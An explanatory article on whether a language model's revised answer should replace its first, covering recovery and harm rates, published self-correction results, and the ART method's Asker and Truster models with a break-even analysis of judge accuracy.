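# Using a second model to decide whether a model's revised answer should replace its first

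## Why not simply take the revised answer?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Given a question, it writes out some reasoning and a conclusion, and its mistakes read as fluently as its correct work. One simple remedy is to show the model the question and its answer and ask for a better version. The model that writes the answers is the generator. Its first complete attempt is the initial answer, and its second, written with the first in view, is the revision. Researchers call this process self-correction when the generator gets no new information between attempts. A judge is a model that assesses answers without seeing the correct one. It can, for instance, rank the revision against the initial answer so that a program can keep the better one.

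A judge can help because a revised answer is sometimes worse than the one it replaces. Suppose a baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells fifteen rolls, leaving 48 − 15 = 33. If the generator answers 33 and is then told to look for mistakes, it may write 33 again, or it may misread the fifteen rolls as an extra batch and change its answer to 63. If it first miscalculates four times twelve as 46 and answers 31, the revision may correct the multiplication and reach 33. It may also repeat 31, or correct the multiplication but subtract wrongly and get 43.

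### Four outcomes and two rates

Revision can leave a right answer right or make it wrong, and it can correct a wrong answer or leave it wrong, sometimes by replacing it with a different wrong answer. A change from wrong to right is a helpful change, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful one. In either case exactly one of the two answers is correct, which makes them a discordant pair. A judge's choice can affect accuracy only on discordant pairs, because in all other pairs both answers are right or both are wrong.

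Two rates describe what revision does to a batch of answers. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision repairs. The harm rate, *h*, is the share of initially right answers that it spoils. If a share *a* of the initial answers is right, accuracy after revision is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive this relation using a "Confidence Level" equal to 1 − *h* and a "Critique Score" equal to *r*. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* is larger than *ah*, so how high *r* must be relative to *h* depends on the generator's initial accuracy, *a*. A generator that gets nine answers in ten right has nine right answers to lose for every wrong one it can fix, so revising every answer raises accuracy only if its recovery rate is more than nine times its harm rate.

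### The dispute of 2023

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues reported gains from having a model comment on its own output, rewrite the output using the comment, and repeat. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction without outside feedback did not improve answers to reasoning problems and often made them worse. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, still presents these two results together when summarizing the field.

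Some of the disagreement came from the experiments rather than the models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recall the criticism that certain early gains depended on the answer key. A procedure that uses the key to revise only wrong answers cannot make a right answer wrong, so its harm rate is always zero, but no answer key is available in real use.

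In the same year, Shridhar and colleagues introduced *SCREWS*, a framework in which the model that wrote the original answer and the revision also chooses between them in a separate step. In their next paper, *The ART of LLM Refinement: Ask, Refine, and Trust*, a second model makes that choice.

### More recent tests

*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,340 college-level problems from ten materials-science textbooks. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, worked on the problems without images in three turns, first answering, then looking for faults in the answer, then revising it. All five were "non-thinking" models, which do not produce long intermediate reasoning before they reply. Revision made 342 correct answers wrong and corrected 233 wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, from 67.0% without self-correction to 62.8% with it. Only Llama 4 Maverick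 improved, by 0.3 points.

In 69.6% of the 342 cases, the review turn reported a fault in a solution that had none, and the revision tried to fix it. Unnecessary concern about rounding was the next most common cause, at 8.7%. The net loss was largest on easy problems (2.6%) and smallest on hard ones (1.1%), as the formula predicts, because easy problems have more correct first answers that revision can spoil. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the losses to the difficulty of checking a solution, which in this field often takes nearly the same knowledge and numerical care as producing one.

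The results of Stav and colleagues at first seem to show the opposite. They tested five models on six benchmarks without outside help, and self-correction raised the score pooled over the models on every benchmark. The largest and steadiest gains came on SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Satisfying values are hard to find but easy to check, by putting them into the formula and reading off each clause. Gains also followed ease of checking within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two other models rated how easy each sub-task's answers are to verify, and the average gain from revision rose with that rating (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision tended to leave scores unchanged or lower them on sub-tasks such as recommending films, which were rated low both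 for verifiability and for the reasoning they require.

Dividing the counts published in both papers gives recovery and harm rates, which are more informative than the changes in accuracy.

| Models and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models pooled, materials science (Zhang and colleagues) | 67% | 14% | 10% | −2.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 79% | 68% | 0.5% | +14.1 points |
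| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam (Stav and colleagues) | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | +6.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, open-ended BBEH (Stav and colleagues) | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 points |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed almost two thirds of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because so few of its first answers were correct. In materials science, the models fixed a larger share of their wrong answers than they spoiled of their correct ones, but their accuracy fell because more of their first answers were correct than wrong. Whether self-correction appears to help or hurt therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are.

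The turnover on Humanity's Last Exam also suggests that a model that discards most of its right answers may be answering again rather than correcting its first answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by comparing revisions with second answers that the same model wrote without seeing its first. They did this over ten runs each, for five models on two tasks with right and wrong answers. Eight of the ten comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Both exceptions involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better with its first answer in view on temporal reasoning and worse on MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 four-option items about mathematical reasoning. Crowdworkers who revised their own MalAlgoQA answers under the same instructions improved from 83% to 88%, so it was possible to gain from revising on these items. However, the instructions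 may have hurt the models' results by asking for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer. On a separate film-rating task, a more neutral wording made the models revise much less and reduced the damage without removing it.

For current reasoning models, which think at length before replying, the measured effects of revision are small and mixed. Tao and colleagues found that revision lowered GPT-5-mini's score on MalAlgoQA from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by contrast, made modest gains. (The strongest models in both papers date from late 2025.) One plausible explanation is that such models have already checked their work by the time they answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in several open models' reasoning on competition mathematics. Reflective steps often made up a third or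 more of the total, and about 85–95% of the rechecks among them only confirmed the existing result. These rechecks happen inside a single answer, so they don't measure the effect of a separate revision, but they suggest that another check of the same kind would find little.

Results differ when the generator can learn something between drafts. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents, which are models that issue commands to a computer and read the output. The researchers replayed each agent's work up to the earliest point where it had a complete solution, and graded that solution. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between that point and the final state. The agents could run their programs and see them fail, so this is not self-correction in the strict sense, and part of the rise may be finishing work they would have done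 anyway. Even with this feedback, the agents detected only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those they detected. When their own checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

### Finding an error and mending it

Revision can fail because the generator misses the error or because it cannot fix it, and the two best-known diagnoses differ on which matters more. Tyen and colleagues (2024), as Tanveer summarises them, blamed detection because models struggled to find logical mistakes in a piece of reasoning but corrected them reliably once told the location. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, blame correction. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, using self-correction and debate among copies of a model, and found that between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. For self-correction alone,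 the range was 65–89%.

"Detection" in the paper means only that the second answer differs from the first, whether or not the model found an error. A right answer that turns wrong therefore counts as a failed correction, as does a wrong answer replaced by another wrong one. Nilayam and colleagues put changes to right answers at under 2% of all changes, but their own figures for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, contradict this. The model changed 21.65% of its answers there, and 34% of the changes ended right, so it repaired its answers on about 7.4% of all questions. Yet accuracy fell by two points, from 66.5% to 64.5%, so harmful changes, from right to wrong, must have affected about 9.4% of questions, or about 43% of all changes. Replies that the grading script could not read may explain part of the drop. The paper puts these below 6%, and even if all of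 them had replaced right answers, harmful changes would still make up about one change in six. So when GPT-4.1 changed a wrong answer, it reached the right one somewhere between 40% and 60% of the time, which is considerably better than the headline range suggests.

The conflict with Tyen and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they told the model where the error was, while Nilayam and colleagues didn't tell it whether its answer was right and counted every changed answer. It remains in dispute whether a model can generally fix an answer it has been told is wrong, and there is more direct evidence on this.

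Tao and colleagues told each model whether its MalAlgoQA answer was right or wrong. With four options, a model that drops a wrong answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o did exactly as well as guessing, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%, about half the guessing rate. Even without the hint, all five models had revised their wrong answers at least three times as often as their right ones, so detecting errors was not the obstacle. The hint helped the weaker models mostly by stopping them from changing correct answers, and all five models kept at least 97% of those.

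Knowing where an error is isn't always enough for a model to correct it, either. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a small detector used a model's internal activity to flag arithmetic steps that looked wrong, and a prompt then had the model redo only the flagged step. The model fixed at most 11.8% of 178 real errors. This is hard to reconcile with the reliable correction Tyen and colleagues described, unless the type of error matters, which it may. A model can retry a faulty inference by a different route, but if it adds two long numbers wrongly, it may well make the same mistake again.

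A model can usually repair a wrong answer when it is given the correct fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's claims and supplies a reference when it flags one. Repair then succeeded in 80–97% of cases, while the share of errors that the system caught ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the kind of claim. Without the reference, the paper puts the chance of repair near zero for obscure facts that the model never learned. Tyen and colleagues were right that detection can be the bottleneck, but this holds when the generator can correct an error once alerted to it. When it can't, it gives another wrong answer or repeats the same one. In materials science, Zhang and colleagues found that 56% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were plain repetitions and 28% were new mistakes.

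Comparing two finished answers is easier than revising one, because if the revision fixes an error, the judge only has to prefer it. There is also some reason to give the comparison to a model that wrote neither answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same kinds of error either in a model's own output or in text from outside. On grade-school mathematics, the outside errors drew 179.5% more corrective words, such as "wait" or "but". Appending "Wait" to the model's own faulty output was enough to trigger correction, so models seem to have the ability but often fail to use it. The count of corrective words measures how readily a model objects, not how often it is right to do so.

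### Keeping and repairing as separate abilities

Measurements by Yang and colleagues give little reason to hope that a cleverer request for revision could replace the judge by getting the generator to fix its wrong answers and leave its right ones alone. Being good at the first evidently does not make a model good at the second. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max both started at about 84%. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers but spoiled 11.6% of its right ones, and lost two points overall. Qwen-Max corrected only 11.6% of its wrong answers but spoiled 0.8% of its right ones, and gained one point.

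Rewording the prompt improves one side of this trade-off and worsens the other. Yang and colleagues tested three prompts with Llama 3 8B on three benchmarks. Asking the question again gave an average recovery rate of 29.3% and a harm rate of 9.1%. A prompt that stressed confidence cut the harm rate to 3.8% but also cut the recovery rate to 14.6%, while one that urged the model to find errors raised recovery to 48.7% and harm to 32.2%. On the grade-school mathematics set, where the model's initial accuracy was 71.0%, the formula gives a revised accuracy of about 78% after the repeated question and 69% after the error-finding prompt, the only one of the three that made the model less accurate. Adding worked examples to the prompt also improved one rate while worsening the other. Fine-tuning improved both, but it requires retraining the generator.

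In principle, choosing between the two answers after revision avoids the trade-off, since a chooser can accept corrections and reject new errors. In the materials-science data, the five models produced 5,125 pairs of answers, and exactly one answer was correct in 575 of them. Always keeping the initial answer gives 67.3% accuracy, and always taking the revision gives 65.2%. Choosing correctly in all 575 pairs would have given 71.9%.

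## How does a second model choose between the two answers?

*The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) pairs a generator with two separately trained models, the Asker and the Truster. The Asker decides whether the generator's initial answer needs revising. If it does, the generator writes a revision, and the Truster decides which of the two answers to keep. ART stands for "ask, refine and trust".

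The Asker is a gate, a rule that decides whether to request a revision. The Truster is an acceptance rule, which chooses between the two answers once both exist. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, draws the same distinction because a gate can save the computation needed to write a revision, whereas an acceptance rule needs the revision to make a comparison.

### One problem from start to finish

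Shridhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a shopping problem. A loyalty card earns $1 off the next purchase for every $20 spent. A customer who spent $80 last time now buys $43 worth of goods, using the rewards and a coupon worth twice as much. The rewards are worth $4 and the coupon $8, so the customer pays $43 − $4 − $8 = $31.

The generator first answered $35. It worked out the $4 and doubled it to $8, but then subtracted only the $8. When the researchers asked the generator to check its own answer, it approved the reasoning and repeated $35.

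In ART, the Asker reads the problem and the initial answer and writes three sub-questions: how much the customer earned in rewards, what the coupon was worth, and what the customer paid. It then decides whether the initial answer addresses all three. Here it decides that the answer does not, so the generator uses the sub-questions to write a revision, which answers them in turn and reaches $31. The Truster scores both solutions, and the system returns the $31 solution because its score is higher. If the Asker had decided that the initial answer addressed all three, the system would have returned $35 without writing a revision or running the Truster.

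It is unclear how far this second answer revises the first, though the Truster's task is the same either way. The paper's text describes the step as refining the initial answer, but its formula gives the generator the problem and the sub-questions without that answer. If the formula is exact, the generator is making a fresh attempt with a list of steps to follow, a possibility Tao and colleagues raised about self-correction in general.

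### Training the Asker

The Askers are LLaMA models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Shridhar and colleagues tested them on two collections of questions. GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and the researchers kept 458 of them for testing.

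Each Asker first learned to solve the training problems from worked solutions. The researchers then had LLaMA 70B answer every training question five times, with different amounts of randomness, and compared the results with the answer key. They labelled wrong answers "Yes", meaning that they needed revision, and right answers "No". This gave about 35,000 labelled answers for GSM8K and 9,000 for StrategyQA. Both datasets come with sub-questions, which the researchers placed before the label in the training text so that the Asker would learn to write sub-questions before giving its verdict.

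The label depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the Asker's verdict that some sub-questions remain unanswered means that the answer is probably wrong. In the loyalty-card problem, for example, the initial answer has a figure for the rewards, the coupon and the payment, but the payment is wrong.

The sub-questions were essential. When the researchers trained Askers to give only the verdict, every version approved every answer. Shridhar and colleagues connect this with the tendency of language models to prefer their own answers, but that explanation fits poorly because the 7B and 13B Askers were judging LLaMA 70B's answers. The Askers may instead have failed to learn any difference between right and wrong answers, in which case the best they could do was always give the more common label. LLaMA 70B solves about 60% of the test problems, and if it did about as well on the training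 problems, the more common label was "No", meaning that no revision was needed.

The Asker's effect also depends on whose answers it was trained on. After training on LLaMA 70B's answers, the 7B Asker raised LLaMA 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.74% to 61.33%. After training on its own answers, it lowered accuracy to 59.21%. The difference was much smaller with the 13B Asker, which raised accuracy to 62.74% after training on LLaMA 70B's answers and 62.39% after training on its own. When ChatGPT was the generator, the source of the training answers hardly mattered, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers resembled neither set.

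A gate can predict that an answer is wrong without predicting whether revision will fix it. *Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) compared these two predictions as training targets. Its gate reads a factual question, a draft answer and five retrieved passages before Llama 3.1 8B attempts a revision. One version was trained to predict whether the draft was correct. The other was trained to predict whether revision would repair the draft, harm it or make no difference, and its average accuracy was 0.23 to 0.68 points higher, depending on the retrieval method. Only the largest of these differences was statistically significant across training runs. Training on correctness alone, as with the Asker, therefore seems to lose some accuracy, but in this experiment it still gave about half or more of the gate's benefit.

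### Training the Truster

Most real pairs of initial answers and revisions can't be used to train the Truster to pick the correct answer. Shridhar and colleagues found that in 80% of cases the revision ended with the same final answer as the original, so both were right or both were wrong.

Each training pair consists of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, both taken from the five answers LLaMA 70B gave to each training question. A question with three right answers and two wrong ones could supply up to six pairs, while a question the model always got right, or always got wrong, could supply none. This produced about 15,000 pairs for GSM8K and 2,300 for StrategyQA.

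Making pairs this way also helps prevent the Truster from learning to prefer a certain style. Both answers in a training pair are first attempts, so the Truster can't identify the correct one by noticing which looks like a revision. Real revisions look different because they work through sub-questions one at a time. In the loyalty-card example, the sub-questions no longer appear at the ranking step, so the two answers look more alike.

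The Truster is a LLaMA 13B model that produces a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a question *x* and an answer *y*. One way to get a number from a language model is to add a layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a score, as *AceMath* (2024) describes for a model that scores mathematical solutions. Training then reduces the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

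−log σ(*r*(*x*, correct) − *r*(*x*, incorrect)).

The sigmoid function, σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), turns the difference between the two scores, *d*, into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the correct answer wins the comparison. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is close to zero when the correct answer scores much higher than the incorrect one, and it grows as that gap shrinks or reverses.

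Suppose the Truster gives the $31 solution a score of 2.0 and the $35 solution a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If both solutions had the same score, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. The gradient that raises the $31 solution's score relative to the $35 solution's is proportional to one minus the probability, so it would be about 4.5 times as large with the scores swapped.

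The loss and the choice depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would change neither. A single score therefore can't be read as the probability that an answer is correct, and one answer will score higher even when both are wrong. ART also sets no minimum margin, so a revision replaces the initial answer even if it scores only slightly higher.

This loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training and usually learn from human preferences. *AceMath* applies it to six candidate solutions per problem, comparing each correct one with each incorrect one. Shridhar and colleagues distinguish their work from ordinary ranking because the Truster's purpose is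 to decide whether to undo a revision. But the Truster's training pairs contain no revisions, so it learns ordinary ranking and differs only in how they use it.

### What each trained model adds in mathematics

The table compares ART using the 13B Asker with a version in which the generator does every step itself. All figures are percentages of GSM8K test questions answered correctly.

| Generator | Initial answer | Self-revision | Self-revision, then own choice | 13B Asker and revision | 13B Asker and revision, then Truster |
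|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B | 59.74 | 59.83 | 60.43 | 62.74 | 63.85 |
| LLaMA 70B Chat | 58.90 | 58.83 | 59.55 | 63.00 | 63.30 |
| ChatGPT (Turbo) | 77.71 | 78.46 | 78.89 | 82.18 | 82.64 |
| ChatGPT (Instruct) | 71.26 | 72.32 | 72.85 | 78.46 | 79.86 |
| GPT-4 | 91.88 | – | – | 93.72 | 94.08 |

For LLaMA 70B, the Asker and the revisions it triggered added 3.00 points, and the Truster added another 1.11. Shridhar and colleagues tested twelve combinations of generator and Asker on GSM8K, and the Truster added between 0.15 and 1.40 points, with an average of 0.6. That is a net gain of 2 to about 18 questions out of 1,319, or 8 on average.

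The paper's headline gain of 5 points over self-refinement therefore comes from the whole pipeline, and mostly from the steps before the Truster acts. For LLaMA 70B, a gain of that size also requires a large Asker. The chat version reached 64.40%, nearly 5 points above its result when it revised its own answers and chose between them, but only with a 70B Asker, which is as large as the generator. With the 7B Asker, the gain was about 1.5 points for both versions of LLaMA 70B. The paper's claim that a 7B model can outperform the self-refinement of a model ten times its size by up to 5 points thus overstates the gain on this task. Small Askers helped ChatGPT more. With the 13B Asker and the Truster, the Instruct version scored 7 points higher than when it revised and chose its own answers.

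The Asker both selects the answers to revise and supplies sub-questions to guide the revision. One result helps separate the effects of these two roles, if the paper's table is labeled correctly. ChatGPT Turbo scored 80.89% when the 7B Asker selected the answers but the generator revised them without sub-questions, compared with 78.16% for self-revision without sub-questions. Selection alone would then account for a gain of 2.7 points.

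The Truster could be good at ranking answers and still add little accuracy, because the Asker has already protected many correct answers from revision, leaving few harmful changes to undo. The 13B Asker sent 36% of LLaMA 70B's answers, about 475, for revision. If a fifth of those revisions changed the final answer, as the 80% figure implies, about 95 answers changed. Accuracy rose by 3 points, or about 40 questions, so helpful changes must have outnumbered harmful ones by 40, and at most 27 of the 95 changes can have been harmful. A perfect judge could have added no more than about 2.1 points by reversing them, and the Truster's 1.11 points would be at least half of that. This limit is approximate because the 80% figure may not hold exactly for these test questions.

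A judge can recover more accuracy when revision loses more. In one setting, LLaMA 70B wrote its initial answers by splitting each problem into sub-questions, and self-revision cut accuracy from 54.66% to 50.26%. Letting LLaMA 70B choose between its own two answers raised accuracy to 54.51%. This gain of 4.25 points is three times the Truster's largest gain and required no trained judge, but it only returned accuracy to roughly its initial level. The paper also reprints a result from SCREWS, where GPT-4's own selection raised accuracy from 90.80% after revision to 93.10%, less than a point below what ART achieved with GPT-4.

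These comparisons can't show how much better the Truster ranks answers than the generator does, because the Asker changes too in every comparison between them. Shridhar and colleagues never gave the Truster the revisions that the generator made without an Asker, and they never let the generator choose after the Asker had selected which answers to revise. They found that the Truster went back to the initial answer about 50% more often than the generator did when choosing for itself, and they credit this for the better results. But going back is an improvement only when the initial answer is right and the revision is wrong. The paper doesn't compare the two judges on the same discordant pairs, which would test their ranking directly.

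It also gives no error bars. The Truster improved accuracy in all twelve GSM8K combinations, which is more convincing than any single gain of a few questions. But all twelve used the same test questions, and apparently the same Truster, so they aren't twelve independent confirmations.

### Why the Truster failed on factual questions

On StrategyQA, the Asker still raised accuracy, but the Truster barely changed it. With the 13B Asker, LLaMA 70B's accuracy rose from 74.45% to 78.38% after revision and to 78.44% after ranking, and ChatGPT's rose from 73.58% to 75.76% and then to 75.86%. With the 7B Asker, the Truster lowered LLaMA 70B's accuracy by 0.10 points and raised ChatGPT's by 0.20 points.

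One question out of 458 changes the score by about 0.22 points, so each of these differences is less than one question, which is too small for a single pass over the test set to produce. The scores may be averages over several runs, or the number of questions may differ slightly from 458. Either way, there is no sign of a useful effect.

Shridhar and colleagues explain that it is hard to rank two factual claims without knowing the facts. One StrategyQA question is whether a greyhound can walk on two legs. The dataset's answer is no, because greyhounds are dogs and dogs walk on four legs. A judge can check much of the solution to a word problem against the numbers in the question, but the greyhound question doesn't contain the facts needed to tell which answer is right. A judge with information about dogs trained to walk on their hind legs might even prefer the answer the dataset counts as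 wrong.

StrategyQA includes the relevant facts with each question, and the researchers gave them to the generator when it wrote its revision. The Truster's formula includes only the question and an answer, so the Truster apparently judged without those facts. Giving it the same facts could have tested the explanation.

Other causes are possible. The Truster had 2,300 training pairs for StrategyQA, less than a sixth of what it had for GSM8K. The labels were probably less reliable too, because faulty reasoning about a yes-or-no question often reaches the right answer by luck, and a training pair would then present that reasoning as the better example. This is less likely in mathematics, where a wrong calculation seldom produces the right number.

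ChatGPT's results suggest that some models can rank factual answers. Self-revision lowered its accuracy on StrategyQA from 73.58% to 70.52%, but when ChatGPT chose between its first and revised answers, its accuracy rose to 74.89%. It must therefore have been able to tell some helpful changes from harmful ones. This is consistent with Shridhar and colleagues' explanation, since ChatGPT probably knew more of the relevant facts than a 13B model did.

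It also weakens the case for ART on this task. ChatGPT scored 74.04% with the 7B Asker and the Truster, lower than the 74.89% it scored without either. Using the 13B Asker instead raised the score to 75.86%, about 1 point above ChatGPT alone. The reported 5-point gain for ChatGPT on StrategyQA compares the Asker's result with self-revision before ChatGPT had chosen between its answers.

Evidence seems to help with decisions about factual revisions. The gate that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained had access to retrieved passages, and on 25,870 test questions it improved accuracy by 1.10 to 1.33 points over revising every answer. A perfect gate would have gained just over 3 points by blocking every harmful revision, but the trained gate let through 38–46% of them. In one case, the draft correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife and the top passage confirmed it, but the revision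 replaced her with Anne of Cleves, whose name appeared in the same passage. The experiment suggests that withholding the facts from the Truster was a serious handicap, but it doesn't show that a Truster with access to evidence would rank two finished answers well, because this gate acts before the revision exists.

### How many answers to revise

Shridhar and colleagues also varied the share of GSM8K answers that the generator revised. Both ChatGPT and LLaMA 70B were most accurate when they revised roughly 30–35% of their answers, and revising all of them made accuracy lower than it was for the initial answers.

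LLaMA 70B gets about 40% of the test questions wrong, so a gate that revises a third of its answers must miss some errors even if it never selects a correct answer. ChatGPT gets only about 22% wrong. When the gate revises a third of ChatGPT's answers, the share that works best, at least a quarter of those answers must already have been correct, and revision could make them wrong.

With LLaMA 70B as the generator, Askers built from MetaMath, a version of LLaMA with extra training on mathematics, triggered fewer revisions than ordinary Askers and led to higher accuracy. The 7B MetaMath Asker flagged 35% of answers for revision, compared with 48% for the ordinary 7B Asker, and accuracy after revision rose from 61.33% to 62.31%. For the 13B versions, the share fell from 36% to 27% and accuracy rose from 62.74% to 64.06%. Accuracy was slightly higher with the MetaMath 13B Asker and no Truster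 than with the ordinary 13B Asker and a Truster.

Newer models don't always benefit from a gate. Zhang tested 28 open-weight models on the same 1,319 GSM8K questions. The gate was a small classifier that used signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to revise it. Revising every answer reduced accuracy for 10 of the 28 models. A selection procedure chose the gate for 11 models, revising every answer for another 11, and keeping every first answer for 6. For Llama 3.1 8B, revising every answer raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%, and the gate added only 0.6 points more.

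Llama 3.1 8B starts from a much lower score than it usually gets on GSM8K, so its large gain may partly reflect first answers that were cut short or badly formatted. Zhang warns that such procedural details can change the measured effects, and calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that training and test data were separate for every model.

### Costs and requirements

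One argument for ART is that it costs less than retraining the generator. According to the paper, LLaMA 70B scores 63.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning, which is additional training on examples of the task. ART reached 63.85% with an unmodified LLaMA 70B, a 13B Asker and the Truster.

| Training task | Model size | Arithmetic operations | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker | 7B | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Truster | 13B | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 |
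| Fine-tuning the generator | 70B | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 75 |

According to Shridhar and colleagues, training the Truster takes 10 times less compute than fine-tuning the generator, and training both small models takes 5 times less. Neither number follows from the compute figures they report. By those figures, training the Asker and the Truster together takes about 3.3 times fewer operations and 15 times fewer GPU hours than fine-tuning the generator. The figures are also for the 7B Asker, with which ART reached only 61.94%, while the comparison with fine-tuning uses the 13B Asker. If training the 13B Asker takes about as many operations as training the Truster, the saving in operations falls to a factor of 2.5.

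The fine-tuned generator is cheaper to run because it answers each question only once. ART needs an initial answer and a verdict from the Asker for every question, and for about a third of them it also needs a second answer from the 70B generator and two scores from the Truster. With enough questions, these extra steps would cancel out the savings from ART's cheaper training.

ART does leave the generator unchanged, which is an advantage because fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT or GPT-4. The same Askers and Truster worked with both of these generators, even though their training answers came from LLaMA 70B. Separate models also seem easier to train than a combined one. When Shridhar and colleagues trained a single LLaMA model to produce the sub-questions, the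 verdict and the revision, it performed worse than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned only to answer the questions.

Both approaches need training questions with known answers, and the Asker also needs sub-questions. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the sub-questions for datasets that lack them, and that facts could be retrieved from tools or databases. They tested neither idea. They also advise against using the method in real settings such as education, because the models' reasoning may be wrong or inconsistent.

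The generators in these experiments date from 2023, and even among them, the strongest gained little from the Truster. GPT-4's first answers were correct on 91.88% of the GSM8K questions, and the Truster added 0.20 percentage points with the 7B Asker and 0.36 with the 13B Asker, or about three and five questions.

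## How accurate must the judge be for its choice to help?

A program can keep every initial answer, take every revision, or follow the judge. Since the first two policies need no judge, a judge is worth using only if following it beats the better of those two. Zhang counted helpful and harmful changes for several combinations of model and task. The break-even points below show how accurate a judge would have to be. They aren't Zhang's own, but they follow from those counts by simple arithmetic.

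### The break-even point

Suppose revision makes *G* helpful changes and *H* harmful ones. Taking every revision then changes the number of right answers by *G* − *H*. Now add a judge that picks the correct answer in a share *p* of discordant pairs, regardless of whether the initial answer or the revision is the correct one. It accepts *pG* helpful changes and lets through (1 − *p*)*H* harmful ones, so compared with keeping every initial answer it gains

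*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

This is positive if *p* is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*), and it exceeds *G* − *H* if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *H*). Both conditions must hold for the judge's choice to help.

Always keeping the initial answer is right in *H* of the *G* + *H* discordant pairs, and always taking the revision is right in the other *G*. A judge therefore helps only if it is right more often than the better of these two fixed policies. When helpful and harmful changes are equally common, any accuracy above 50% is enough. The more one kind outnumbers the other, the more accurate the judge must be.

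In one of Zhang's cases, revision by Llama 3.1 8B did far more good than harm on GSM8K. In another, revision by Llama 3.1 70B did slightly more harm than good on BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful changes, *G* | 381 | 122 |
| Harmful changes, *H* | 44 | 159 |
| Accuracy if always keeping | 17.4% | 89.3% |
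| Accuracy if always revising | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy with a judge right on 80% of discordant pairs | 39.9% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy with a perfect judge | 46.3% | 93.1% |
| A judge helps if right on more than | 89.6% | 56.6% |

A judge that is right 80% of the time would improve accuracy by two points on BoolQ and lower it by three on GSM8K, relative to the better fixed policy. On GSM8K it would block about 35 harmful changes but also reject about 76 corrections. So whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task. Tao and colleagues found that models make helpful and harmful revisions at comparable rates, and where that holds, even a mediocre judge should help.

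### When the judge errs more in one direction

Few judges are as reliable at accepting helpful changes as at rejecting harmful ones. If a judge accepts a share *s* of the helpful changes and rejects a share *t* of the harmful ones, its gain over keeping every initial answer is *sG* − (1 − *t*)*H*, and its gain over taking every revision is *tH* − (1 − *s*)*G*. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives the first formula, in terms of probabilities, for a team that adopts only some of a reviewer's corrections.

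The kind of mistake a judge makes can matter as much as how many it makes. On GSM8K, even a judge that blocked all 44 harmful changes would have to accept more than 88.5% of the helpful ones to beat always accepting the revision. On BoolQ, a judge that accepted every helpful change would have to block only 38 of the 159 harmful ones to beat always keeping the first answer.

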